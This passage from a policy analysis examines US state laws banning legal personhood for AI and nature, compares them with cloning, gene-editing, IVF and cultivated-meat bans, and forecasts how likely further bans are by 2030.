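| Challenging the whole law at once | The law is valid in many uses, such as stopping animals from voting or marrying | The court should judge the blanket ban, not hand-picked examples |
| Political question | Courts have no workable standard for deciding which animals deserve rights | The court only has to compare a statute with the constitution |

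A political question is one that judges leave to the elected branches of government. The plaintiffs had the stronger argument here, because a court can decide whether a legislature exceeded its powers without deciding whether elephants deserve liberty. The state had also relied on a 2021 case in which Utah's Supreme Court rejected a similar objection and held that judges could hear petitions to change a person's legal sex.

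The state seems to have the stronger argument on the separation of powers itself. Legislatures often override the common law, and the plaintiffs concede in their complaint that legislatures may "create, define, and modernize the law". The plaintiffs needed to show that a blanket instruction about who can hold rights is different in kind from an ordinary change in the law. That argument isn't silly, but to accept it, a court would have to protect a power that no American court has used for an animal or an AI system.

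According to Liebman, the trial court dismissed the case on 8 May 2025 on grounds of justiciability, meaning that it did not think the dispute was one for a court to decide. The new statute on standing had taken effect the day before. The timing suggests that the statute was the reason for the dismissal but doesn't prove it, because justiciability covers political questions as well as standing.

Later accounts disagree about the status of the case. The State Bar of Michigan's *Animal Law Section Newsletter* (2025) describes it as still pending in November 2025, and Rost, writing in *The Regulatory Review* in 2026, also calls it pending. Liebman gives the case number and the date of the court's order, so his account is probably right. An appeal would explain the difference, but neither the newsletter nor Rost mentions one.

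The dismissal leaves the constitutional question open, and the end of public-interest standing makes it harder to raise again. The most obvious challengers to a personhood ban are those it excludes, but an AI system or an elephant can't sue in Utah without first being recognised as a legal person. A human challenger would need to show a personal loss.

In their motion, the state's lawyers imagined one such person, a disgruntled relative challenging a will that leaves money to a pet, and suggested that the dispute could test the law. A case like this may well be the first in which Utah's courts have to interpret it. That would be odd for a statute about rivers and AI, but the relative would have a financial reason to read the law as broadly as possible. Someone who left money for the upkeep of an AI companion would have a weaker case than the pet owner, since a Utah statute expressly allows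 trusts for pets.

### What counts as AI, and what counts as personhood

Utah's law defines "body of water" and "land" but not "artificial intelligence", and Idaho's defines no terms at all. The missing definition matters less because both laws also exclude inanimate objects, so a judge who doubted whether a program was intelligent could call it an object instead. Mixtures of person and machine would be harder to classify. Utah defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, so a patient with a computer implanted in her brain would still count, but a detailed software copy of her brain, which nobody can make today, probably would not.

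The meaning of "personhood" is a more immediate problem. Utah defines it as a person's "legal rights and obligations", which could mean the whole set of rights or any one of them. The Nonhuman Rights Project reads it as any one of them, which is why it worries about pet trusts. Senator Michael Kennedy seems to have preferred to read it as the whole set. Liebman recounts that at the Senate committee hearing, Kennedy suggested the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person.

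Kennedy's reading of the ban would let Utah make an AI agent liable for damages, but the Nonhuman Rights Project's reading would not. A legislature that wanted to keep this option could settle the question by adding a sentence to its ban, but Utah's has not.

### Companies run by AI systems

The most useful way around a personhood ban is to give an AI system control of a legal entity that has rights, without giving the system any rights of its own. A founder could set up an ordinary limited liability company and sign an agreement requiring it to follow a particular program's decisions. The company would own the bank account, sign the contracts and appear in court, while the program would choose what to buy, whom to hire and when to sue.

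The founder might have to remain a member in name, since many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period. A court could also hold the founder responsible for fraud or dissolve the company. These limits come from company law rather than the personhood ban.

Linda Halsey made a similar argument in the *Idaho Law Review* in 2024. According to Liebman's summary, she thinks Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" that operate through AI. The conflict is clear in the law's text, which denies personhood to AI and, in the next sentence, protects the personhood of companies without specifying who or what must run them.

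That second sentence also has an ambiguous cutoff date. It protects any business entity that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022, which could mean either the kinds of entity recognised by then or the individual companies that existed by then. The second reading would leave a bakery founded in 2023 unprotected, which the legislature can't have wanted. On the first reading, a program could still run an ordinary company, because that form predates the cutoff. But the sentence would not protect a new form that Idaho later created for companies with no humans in charge.

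Halsey proposes repeal, but legislators who dislike AI-run companies could instead remove the conflict by requiring every company to have a human manager who answers for its decisions. This requirement would do more than a personhood ban to keep AI systems away from property, because it would cover control of the company as well as the name on the account. Like Ohio's proposed rule against AI managers, it would also give a regulator something to enforce.

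### Persons from elsewhere

Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's ban, worried about nonhumans arriving with legal personhood granted abroad. She told a committee about an orangutan that had gained personhood in another country and then moved to Florida, with the understanding that "its personhood status would follow it into our country". She was probably thinking of Sandra, whom an Argentine judge had declared a nonhuman person and who moved to a Florida sanctuary in 2019. Liebman calls the sponsors' horror stories apocryphal, and no American court is known to have treated Sandra as a person.

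Nichols's law may not cover her own example. It provides that AI systems and animals "shall not be granted personhood" in Idaho, but a court that accepted personhood granted in Argentina could say that it was granting nothing itself. Utah's drafters avoided this problem by forbidding officials to grant or "recognize" personhood. An Idaho judge would probably reject the Argentine status anyway, since American courts can refuse to apply foreign rulings that offend local policy.

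It is harder for a state to ignore other American states, because the Constitution requires it to honour their courts' final judgments, even when it dislikes the law behind them. If Nevada made AI agents legal persons and a Nevada court ordered a Utah resident to pay one of them $10,000, Utah's judges would probably have to enforce the judgment, despite Utah's ban on recognising the agent. Utah would have much more freedom to refuse to recognise an AI system that had a Nevada certificate but no judgment.

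Using a company would be even easier. States routinely let companies from other states do business and sue, so a Delaware company run by software could operate in Utah like any other Delaware company. Utah's list of things excluded from personhood doesn't mention companies.

State bans also cannot override federal law. If Congress let AI systems hold patents, Idaho could not prevent it, and federal courts would not consult the Idaho Code when deciding patent cases.

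### Can a legislature bind itself?

Utah's law unusually lists the legislature among the bodies that may not grant personhood. The Nonhuman Rights Project took this literally and objected that the law would bar "all future Utah legislative assemblies" from changing course. It argued that this was unconstitutional, citing a 1948 Utah case against laws that nobody can repeal.

The same case suggests the fear is exaggerated. If a legislature can't pass an unrepealable law, a court would most naturally treat this one as an ordinary statute that a later majority can change. The reference to the legislature would then have little legal force, and the court wouldn't need to strike it down.

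Utah's ban could still cause some trouble because it applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A court might rule that it overrides a future act that quietly gave AI agents some legal status. A careful sponsor would have to repeal the ban or write in an explicit exception to it, which would alert opponents. Local councils can't do either, so a city that wanted to give rights to a river or an AI system would need the state to change the law first.

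### Do unenforced laws discourage research?

Rost uses a comparison with the 1996 limit on federal gun research to argue that a law can discourage people from work it doesn't forbid. He says officials acted on the signal from Congress "without any enforcement needed".

Congress also took $2.6 million out of the agency's budget for injury research, the amount the agency had spent on gun research the year before, and set it aside for other work. Officials had just seen Congress punish them, and they knew it would vote on their budget again the next year. The example is good evidence that a vague rule backed by a threat to funding can frighten people away from legal work, but AI personhood bans carry no such threat, so it is poor evidence about them.

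Embryo research offers a closer comparison, and it also points to funding as a means of enforcement. The New Atlantis describes how scientists in Oregon first made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, after paying women up to $5,000 for their eggs. Oregon had no law on cloning, but California forbids such payments for research, so publicly funded laboratories there could not use the new cells, even though nobody was prosecuted.

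A 1973 Minnesota statute makes it a crime to use a living human embryo in most experiments, which on its face seems to forbid research that destroys one. According to The New Atlantis, the state's scientists don't understand it that way. The criminal law has apparently discouraged them less than a funding condition discouraged their colleagues in California.

Judging by these cases, Idaho's and Utah's bans are unlikely to reduce research on AI sentience. The bans put no condition on grants, and a professor at a state university can study whether a machine feels pain without anyone recognizing it as a legal person. Rost is also concerned about oversight of AI in health care, finance and the military, but federal bodies do much of that oversight, and state personhood laws don't bind them.

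A non-sentience declaration could do more harm. If Ohio passed its bill, a cautious official at a state agency might decide that a study of suffering in AI systems was a waste of public money, since the law had already declared those systems non-sentient. The official would be wrong about what the law required, but nobody would have much reason to correct the mistake. This is a plausible version of Rost's argument, but it would be hard to test because few people work on the subject and most of them are outside Ohio.

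Lawyers may be easier to discourage than scientists, since they can see from a statute, before filing a case, that they will lose. By January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project had gone to court for animals in six states, none of them Idaho or Utah. But it had not brought such a case in either state before the bans, so the bans may not be the reason.

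## Is human cloning the right precedent for AI?

Cloning bans resemble AI personhood bans more in their politics than in their content. Legislators passed both early, often by large majorities, and voters gave up little. But an AI personhood ban withholds a legal status rather than forbidding an act, as a cloning ban does. In content, the closest AI equivalent of a cloning ban would be a ban on building sentient machines, which the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed in 2021. Apparently no legislature has passed one.

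### What the bans have in common

Sponsors of cloning bans and of AI personhood bans both acted before the thing they feared had happened. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's AI bill, wanted to "get ahead of the game", according to Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. The sponsors of cloning bans had better evidence that something was coming, because Dolly the sheep had shown that the technique worked in a mammal, whereas no experiment has shown that a machine can feel.

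Bans on cloning and on AI personhood also both try to keep humans distinct from manufactured things. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's ban on AI personhood, as saying, "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences." Opponents of cloning feared that people would start manufacturing children, while opponents of AI personhood fear that courts will rank manufactured things alongside children. These fears are related, but they call for different laws.

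The similarity that matters most for forecasting is that neither ban deprived most voters of anything they wanted, since hardly anyone wanted to clone themselves or wants to see a chatbot sue. In the Idaho Senate debate, Liebman reports, Senator James Patrick said that he loved his tractor and his car, "but they don't count". The lack of demand helps explain the lopsided votes, but it is a weak reason to single out cloning as the precedent, because legislatures ban plenty of things that hardly anyone wants.

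### Where the comparison breaks down

A cloning law written like Utah's AI law would let anyone clone a child but bar courts from recognising the child as a person. Nobody proposed such a law, and it would have been monstrous, because a cloned child would obviously be a person. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* adopts the law professor Jessica Berg's theory that anyone who is biologically human and born alive is a natural person, regardless of how they were conceived.

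Legislators who banned human cloning didn't have to worry that the law would wrong a clone, because a child born in breach of the ban would have the same legal protection as any other child. A ban on AI personhood does carry that risk. If it rests on a mistake about machine feelings, it leaves a being that can suffer without legal standing to complain.

AI also has a mass market, which human cloning never had. The Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), which studies policy for the state's legislature, cites survey findings in its *Research Plan* (2026) that about two-thirds of teenagers use AI and about one in eight turn to chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice. This large commercial difference matters for only some AI laws. A law on how companies build AI could affect products that these people use every day, but a personhood ban doesn't, because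 they can use a chatbot whatever its legal status.

AI has also had no single event like Dolly. The closest equivalent, at least for sentience, came in June 2022, when a Google engineer claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Journalists from around the world called Metzinger about it. But Idaho's governor had signed the first personhood ban more than two months earlier, and no known statute resulted from the claim. Utah's bill began with a constituent's suggestion. Its sponsor, Walt Brooks, told a committee that he "just laughed" at first, then searched for "personhood" online and became alarmed by what environmental lawyers were doing with the term.

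### A ban on building sentient AI

In its content, Metzinger's proposal is much closer to a cloning ban. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons.
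- Conscious machines might suffer, and they could come to outnumber human beings by far.
- Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or of suffering in anything other than animals, so nobody can say that the risk is small.
- Researchers should therefore stop trying to build such machines until they understand suffering better, and governments should pay for the work of understanding it.

Under Metzinger's working definition, a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, can be in states it wants to avoid, and cannot see that its self-model is only a model. A machine that met the last condition would experience a bad state as simply happening to it, the way people experience pain. Metzinger claims that all four conditions are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. If he is right, an engineer could prevent a machine from suffering by reliably blocking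 any one of them, and a moratorium could exempt machines built this way.

The main medical argument against cloning was also about harm to the being scientists would create. Sponsors of AI personhood bans, however, worry about people, companies and farms, and rarely about the machine. Like President Clinton's commission in 1997, Metzinger proposed a ban with an end date, along with more study.

The case for a moratorium on artificial sentience depends partly on whether anyone could enforce it. Nobody can yet inspect a machine and establish that it is conscious, so Metzinger relies on what the researchers intend or know. In an interview for the Sentience Institute's *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he said that at least four research groups had more or less told him they would build a conscious machine if they could. The moratorium would stop those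 groups but not machine learning in general, and he accepted that no law could forbid people from creating consciousness by accident. If machine sentience does arrive, it may well be an unplanned by-product of commercial systems that the moratorium would not have covered.

One can also object to Metzinger's moral premise that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Someone who thinks it would be good to create a happy machine will see a drawback to the moratorium that he leaves out. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues instead that the proposal, as he formulated it, rests on a category error. But Metzinger's argument starts from not knowing whether machines can suffer, so a critic would have to show that they can't in order to remove the risk. Metzinger also concedes that the research needed to understand suffering might produce the first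 machine that suffers.

### Has any legislature taken it up?

Metzinger lectured on his ideas at the European Parliament in October 2017. From 2018 to 2020 he sat on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. He reports that the group briefly discussed artificial suffering and deliberately removed it from the final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought talk of long-term risks would spoil their marketing. This is one participant's account, and other members may simply have found the subject far-fetched. Metzinger told the Sentience Institute that he would "never dream" of anyone acting on the proposal, though he thought one region could usefully set an example. Most Americans tell pollsters that they would ban sentient AI, so lack of public support isn't the obstacle. Metzinger blamed politicians' incentives, since they gain nothing from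 a subject that sounds like science fiction.

The nearest American bill targeted how AI systems behave, not whether they are sentient. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) would have made it a Class A felony, the state's most serious grade, to knowingly train an AI system to "act as a sentient human", to provide emotional support or to simulate a human being. Anyone harmed could also have sued for $150,000. The ban would have applied even to chatbots that feel nothing, but it would have allowed a sentient machine that wasn't trained to do any of these things. The National Law Review objected that the bill would outlaw core features of nearly every major chatbot.

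On 23 April 2026 both chambers of Tennessee's legislature replaced the text of Senate Bill 1493, which would have limited what companies can build, with a request for a study. The vote was 27 to 0 in the Senate and 88 to 0 in the House, according to FastDemocracy. TACIR must report by 31 January 2027. Tennessee's ban on AI personhood also became law on 23 April, so the same legislators restricted AI's legal status while postponing limits on companies. The two bills are hard to compare, because Senate Bill 1493 was exceptionally broad and its penalty exceptionally harsh, and a modest version might have passed.

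Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that it covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Like the cloning bans, this would be an act ban, but it defines the banned systems by their capabilities, regardless of whether they feel anything. The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

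A state that declares AI non-sentient would have particular trouble adopting Metzinger's idea. Missouri's *HB 1769*, for example, would have declared AI systems non-sentient "for all purposes under state law". Under such a law, a prosecutor could hardly charge an engineer with building a sentient machine, because no AI system would legally count as sentient.

### Gene-edited babies

Forecasters will naturally think of a precedent that fits what they already expect, such as cloning if they expect bans or test-tube babies if they expect acceptance. Looking at several technologies with different outcomes gives some protection against this bias.

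Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit, is the case most like cloning. In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, whom he had tried to make resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators found that he had set up the project in secret in June 2016 and recruited eight couples using forged ethics papers, according to *Making sense of it all*. The husbands had HIV, which disqualified them from fertility treatment, so his team had other people take the blood tests for them. Two of the women gave birth to three babies in total.

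*Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* explains that Chinese guidelines already prohibited editing embryos for reproduction. They also prohibited reproductive cloning, but no criminal law named either act. Prosecutors therefore charged He Jiankui and two colleagues with practising medicine without the necessary qualifications. On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Because the charge depended on the defendants' lack of medical qualifications, a licensed doctor who did the same thing might have been harder to convict.

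China's legislature closed that gap in December 2020, about 25 months after the announcement, with a clause that took effect on 1 March 2021. According to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, it punishes anyone who implants a "genetically edited or cloned human embryo" in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison in serious cases. China made implanting a cloned embryo a crime nearly 24 years after Dolly, in a law prompted by a different scandal. Idaho's statute came to cover AI in much the same way.

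The United States Congress, which never managed to ban cloning, used the federal budget to restrict gene editing of human embryos. In April 2015 Chinese scientists reported that they had edited human embryos in the laboratory. That December, Congress added a clause to a spending law that stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with such an embryo. Congress has to renew the clause with each annual budget. The clause didn't reopen the fight over embryo research because it passed as part of a much larger bill and didn't restrict privately funded laboratory research.

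Few patients stood to lose much from a ban on heritable editing, though some people did want it. In 2019 the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov was in contact with at least one couple who hoped to avoid passing on deafness. But Xue and Shang (2022), in *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*, point out that most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, which is safer and cheaper than editing.

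### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) caused similar alarm but had a very different outcome. Doctors in England delivered Louise Brown, the first baby conceived outside the body, on 25 July 1978. Critics, including Leon Kass, later a leading opponent of cloning, had warned for years that such children might be born damaged and that the method would turn having children into a kind of manufacture. The Catholic Church still condemns the procedure.

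Neither Britain nor the United States banned IVF. Britain set up a committee in 1982 and passed a licensing law in 1990, more than 12 years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby born through IVF. Illinois came closer to a ban in 1979, with a law that gave anyone who fertilised an egg outside the body the same legal duties towards the embryo as a guardian has towards a child. A couple and their doctor challenged the law in court. Costa Rica's constitutional court stopped IVF there in 2000, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found in 2012 that this violated the rights of infertile couples. By then millions of families had children born through IVF.

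Alabama's dispute over frozen embryos may be the most useful part of this history for thinking about AI personhood. On 16 February 2024 the state's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under a wrongful death law. Several clinics stopped treatment because they feared lawsuits. The strongly anti-abortion legislature gave the clinics legal immunity, and the governor signed the law on 6 March, 19 days after the ruling, which is also how long Britain took to pass its emergency cloning ban. The Alabama legislators protected the people using the technology without deciding whether an embryo was a person, which left the court's ruling on embryos' status in place.

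### Rights for rivers and lakes

The AI bans grew directly out of laws against giving legal rights to nature. The legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed rights for forests and rivers in 1972, and in 2006 the Pennsylvania town of Tamaqua became the first American municipality to recognise rights of nature. Liebman counts about fifty municipalities, seven tribal nations and six countries that have since done the same.

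State legislatures reacted once legal rights for nature began to affect farmers and developers. In February 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave legal rights to Lake Erie, which farm fertiliser pollutes. A farm sued the city at once. Ohio's legislature added a clause against such rights to the state budget, which the governor signed that July, less than five months after the vote. A federal court struck down Toledo's measure in 2020 anyway. Florida passed a similar clause, also in 2020, while residents of Orange County were campaigning for rights for two local rivers. The clause was part of a long bill on water quality that passed both chambers unanimously.

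Farmers also influenced Idaho's law. Nichols told a Senate committee that the agriculture industry had brought her the issue because it feared legal rights for livestock. In Washington state, Representative Hunter Abell called his bill a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda", according to The Regulatory Review. In Mind Matters' *Utah Goes Up Against “Nature Rights”*, Wesley J. Smith, a conservative writer who campaigns against rights for nature, lists Utah as the fourth state to restrict them, after Ohio, Florida and Idaho. He treats Utah's law as a victory over environmentalists and mentions AI only when quoting it.

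These laws resemble the AI bans more than cloning bans do, because they also deny a legal status. But some towns had already granted the rights in question, and a farmer could say who might sue him, while the AI clauses had no comparable opponent.

### Cultivated meat

Cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without slaughtering an animal, shows how quickly legislatures can act when an existing industry gains from a ban. Federal regulators cleared two companies to sell cultivated chicken on 21 June 2023. Florida's governor signed a ban on its manufacture and sale 315 days later, on 1 May 2024, and Alabama's governor signed one the following week. By the end of 2025 seven states had passed bans, although those in Indiana and Texas last only two years. Italy had banned the product in late 2023, with strong support from the country's main farmers' organisation.

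Ranchers supported the Florida ban because it removed a future competitor, but the trade association for the large meat packers, some of which had invested in cultivated meat, opposed such bans. Upside Foods, one of the two chicken companies, sued Florida. Investors had put billions of dollars into the technology worldwide, but almost no American had eaten the product, so legislators heard from companies and rarely from disappointed customers.

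### Which features went with bans?

The table gives the earliest relevant ban for each case. For gene editing, it uses China's criminal law, because that was the response to He's announcement.

| Case | Trigger event | Response time | Commercial interests and users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Dolly, February 1997 | 7 months (California) | Nobody sold cloned children; biotechnology firms wanted research cloning | Bans in many countries and 18 American states, none from Congress |
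| Heritable gene editing | He's announcement, November 2018 | 25 months (China) | Very few patients without a safer choice | A crime in China; blocked through the budget in the United States |
| IVF | Birth of Louise Brown, July 1978 | No ban in Britain or the United States; British licensing law after 12 years | Infertile couples and, soon, a large industry | Wide acceptance, with regulation |
| Rights for nature | Toledo's vote, February 2019 | 5 months (Ohio) | Farmers and developers gained from the ban | Bans in at least four states, two of which also cover AI |
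| Cultivated meat | Approval for sale, June 2023 | 10 months (Florida) | Start-ups with few customers; ranchers gained | Bans in seven states by the end of 2025 |
| AI personhood | None | Cannot be measured | Huge AI industry, but nobody relies on AI personhood | Laws in four states |

IVF was accepted even though the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was front-page news around the world, so a dramatic trigger doesn't explain why some of these cases ended in bans and others in acceptance. The presence of an industry that stood to gain from a ban doesn't explain it either. Ranchers and farmers helped to get cultivated meat and rights for nature banned, but no industry profited from the bans on cloning or gene editing.

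The number of people who wanted each technology or right fits the pattern of bans better. Few people would miss any of the four that legislators banned, while IVF offered something many couples badly wanted. Money alone seems not to have been enough to prevent a ban, because cultivated meat had rich investors. Rights for nature fit less well, since whole towns voted for them, but the ban took away a principle those voters supported more than anything they used.

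On this measure, AI personhood belongs with the banned cases. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, but hardly any of them need it to be a legal person. A ban on building sentient AI could resemble either group, depending on its wording. Tennessee's felony bill would have covered ordinary chatbots, so it would have had as many losers as a ban on IVF. Metzinger's version would affect a few laboratories deliberately trying to create consciousness, so in that respect it resembles a cloning ban.

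### How little so few cases can prove

Only one of the five completed cases ended in acceptance, and it was also the case where by far the most people wanted the technology. If demand had no effect on the outcome, the accepted case would still have the highest demand one time in five by chance. That would be weak evidence even if someone had chosen demand as the explanation before seeing the outcomes. Choosing it afterwards weakens the evidence further, because with only five cases and a dozen features to choose from, at least one feature is likely to match the outcomes by chance.

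Besides demand, IVF differed from the others in how the public first heard of it. IVF became known through a healthy baby, while cloning became known through a sheep and then Richard Seed's plan to clone humans. If a healthy cloned child had appeared in 1997 before anyone had time to object, the cloning bans might have been very different. He Jiankui presented his gene-edited babies as healthy and China still passed a ban, but most couples had a safer alternative to gene editing.

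The cases aren't independent either. China banned edited and cloned embryos in the same sentence. Idaho and Utah banned personhood for rivers and AI in the same statutes, so treating those laws as a precedent for AI partly counts the AI bans twice. Florida was early to ban both rights for nature and cultivated meat, which may reflect its legislature more than either subject.

The response times are also less comparable than they look. With fifty American states, the first to act will usually be quick, while China has only one national legislature. The first state's speed is also a poor guide to how quickly the others will act, as it was with cloning, where the typical state ban took seven years.

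Finally, people remember the technologies that legislators acted on. Surgeons first transplanted a human heart in December 1967, from a donor with catastrophic brain damage, and critics asked whether such donors were really dead. American states later rewrote the legal definition of death, which made the operations easier. The alarm faded, so heart transplants seldom appear on lists of morally alarming technologies today. A fairer test would start with a list of everything that caused this kind of alarm, compiled by someone who didn't yet know how legislatures had responded.

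## How likely are more AI personhood bans, and how soon?

There is about a 60 percent chance that another American state will ban AI personhood by the end of 2027. The middle estimate is that four more states will have banned it by the end of 2030, though anything from one to nine would be unsurprising. The table gives estimates as of 5 December 2026.

| Event | Deadline | What counts | Estimate |
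|---|---|---|---|
| Another state ban | End of 2027 | A first ban in any state beyond the present four | 60% |
| Number of new state bans | End of 2030 | States, not bills, under the same test | 4 (probably 1 to 9) |
| Federal ban | End of 2030 | An act of Congress denying AI systems legal personhood under federal law | 8% |
| Repeal or court defeat | End of 2030 | A legislature repeals a state's ban, or a court strikes it down as applied to AI and the ruling still stands at the deadline | 6% |
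| National ban outside the United States | End of 2030 | A new national law that expressly denies AI systems legal personhood | 25% |
| Ban on building sentient AI | End of 2030 | A law of any country or American state that forbids people to develop AI because it is, or may be, sentient | 3% |

### What counts as a ban

A poorly worded question can make a good forecaster score badly. The forecasting site Metaculus posted *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?* (2017) in January of that year. Forecasters, 26 in all, gave it a 25 percent chance, and it resolved as "Yes" on 23 February. But the Parliament had only asked the European Commission to consider a new status for robots, and no robot gained legal personhood.

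A state statute counts as a ban here if it forbids public bodies to treat an AI system as a legal person or excludes AI by name from the definition of "person". A statute that only declares AI non-sentient, or only denies it a single right such as marriage, doesn't count.

The relevant date is the day the bill becomes law. AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the date of enactment as 1 May 2024, which is six weeks after the governor signed the bill and apparently the day the law took effect. For a bill signed in late 2027, a gap like this could determine whether the forecast is correct.

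### Working out the chance for 2027

If legislatures pass bans at a steady average rate of *r* per year, and one ban doesn't affect the chance of another, the chance of at least one ban in *t* years is 1 − exp(−*rt*). To derive this, we can divide the *t* years into *n* short periods. The chance of a ban in each period is about *rt/n*, so the chance of no ban in any of them is about (1 − *rt/n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−*rt*) as the periods get shorter.

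Idaho's governor signed the first AI personhood ban on 31 March 2022, 4.68 years ago. Four laws in 4.68 years is 0.85 a year. At that rate, the chance of no new ban in one year is exp(−0.85), or 0.43, which leaves a 57 percent chance of at least one. One year is the right period because few legislatures will act in the rest of December.

That calculation slightly overstates the rate because the period starts on the day of Idaho's law, so it was certain to include at least one law. Leaving Idaho out gives three laws, or 0.64 a year, and a 47 percent chance of at least one in a given year.

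| What one counts | Laws | Years | Rate per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four AI laws | 4 | 4.68 | 0.85 | 57% |
| AI laws after Idaho's | 3 | 4.68 | 0.64 | 47% |
| AI laws after Idaho's, without North Dakota | 2 | 4.68 | 0.43 | 35% |
| Cloning bans in the first six years | 8 | 6 | 1.33 | 74% |
| The same, with Missouri's funding limit | 9 | 6 | 1.5 | 78% |

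North Dakota has its own row because people disagree about whether its definition of "person" is a ban. Excluding that law lowers the estimate by 12 points.

Three events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. Assuming a steady rate, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 1.66 events a year, which implies a chance of between 16 and 81 percent for 2027. Narrowing that range requires judgment.

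### Adjusting the estimate

The midpoint of the two main AI figures is 52 percent. The percentage-point adjustments below are judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Consideration | Change | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the AI base rates | – | 52% |
| More bills, but few that pass | +12 | 64% |
| Every legislature meets in 2027 | +3 | 67% |
| Copying makes laws bunch together | −4 | 63% |
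| Party control and federal pressure | −3 | 60% |

**More bills.** Alexander and Caviola wrote in AI Frontiers that since 2025 legislators have introduced these bills "at an accelerating rate". This is the best reason to go above the base rate, but bills are cheap. Of the eight states known to have had one in the 2025–2026 sessions, only Tennessee has passed it. If six states without a ban tried in 2027 and each had a one in eight chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (7/8)⁶, or 55 percent. With ten states it would be 74 percent. (One in eight is a little generous for a single year, since most of those legislatures had two.)

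Cloning bans are a similar reason for caution. Feder counted 22 more states with pending bills in May 2003, but only four states passed a first ban between then and the end of 2005.

The base rate counts only bills that passed both chambers, so failures in the second chamber don't call for a separate deduction. They are, however, a reason not to give the new bills more than 12 points. Oklahoma's bill, for example, was one of three AI bills sponsored by Cody Maynard, all of which passed the House and stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*. He explained that "a lot of bills got caught up in the Senate this year". He expects to bring some of the ideas back, but he can run only eight bills a year, so a personhood ban has to compete with his other proposals.

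Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so all fifty state legislatures should meet in 2027. That means three more states without a ban could pass one than in an even-numbered year. The effect is small, though, and three of the four existing laws passed in even-numbered years. Many legislatures can also carry a 2027 bill over into 2028, as Tennessee's did with its 2025 bill.

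**Party control.** Republican majorities passed all four laws, and most Republican-controlled legislatures have not yet passed a ban, so many more states could. Democrats have also supported some of the AI-only bills, and a Democrat is sponsoring Kentucky's. Her party is in the minority there, and the state's odd-year session lasts only 30 working days.

President Trump's order discouraging state AI laws is a reason to lower the estimate slightly. HPPR names Florida, Utah and Oklahoma among the Republican-led states that have held back. Maynard doesn't think the order applied to his bills, since none of them regulated how businesses use AI, and he is probably right. But a Senate leader who wants to avoid AI legislation for a year may not make that distinction.

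### Why copying breaks the formula

Legislators copy one another's bills, so the formula wrongly assumes that one state's law has no effect on the next state's. Once a law passes in one state, sponsors elsewhere can reuse its text and cite its passage when arguing for their own bills.

When legislatures copy each other, laws come in bunches with gaps between them. If the average really is 0.85 laws a year but laws always arrive in pairs, there would be 0.425 pairs a year. The chance of at least one law in a year would then be 35 percent, instead of 57 percent if laws arrived independently. A shared cause, such as Congress blocking all state AI laws at once, can produce the same pattern.

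States also copied each other's cloning laws, and the formula still fit those fairly well. After California's cloning ban, 17 more states passed a first ban between 1998 and 2015, or 0.94 a year. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one ban in 61 percent of years. The actual share was 10 or 11 years out of 18 (56 or 61 percent), depending on the uncertain date of Iowa's law. The AI laws haven't bunched either, with one each in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026. The deduction for copying is therefore only four points.

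### How many by 2030?

Over four years, the AI rates of 0.64 and 0.85 laws a year imply about three more laws, and the cloning rates imply five or six. An average of 1.1 a year, or 4.4 in total, is a reasonable compromise. It gives more weight to the AI record because stem cell politics drove many of the later cloning bans, and AI personhood has no equivalent yet.

A fixed rate of 1.1 new bans a year implies only a 1 percent chance of no new bans by the end of 2030, which is far too confident. It is better to treat the rate as unknown. If it follows a gamma distribution (a standard choice for an unknown rate) with mean *m* and shape *k*, the chance of no bans in *t* years is (*k*/(*k* + *mt*))ᵏ. A smaller *k* means more uncertainty about the rate. With *m* = 1.1 and *k* = 3, the chance of no new bans is 39 percent for 2027 alone and 7 percent for 2027 through 2030. The 2027 figure implies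 a 61 percent chance of at least one new ban that year, consistent with the 60 percent estimate above.

| New states with a ban by the end of 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| 1 or 2 | 26% |
| 3 to 5 | 37% |
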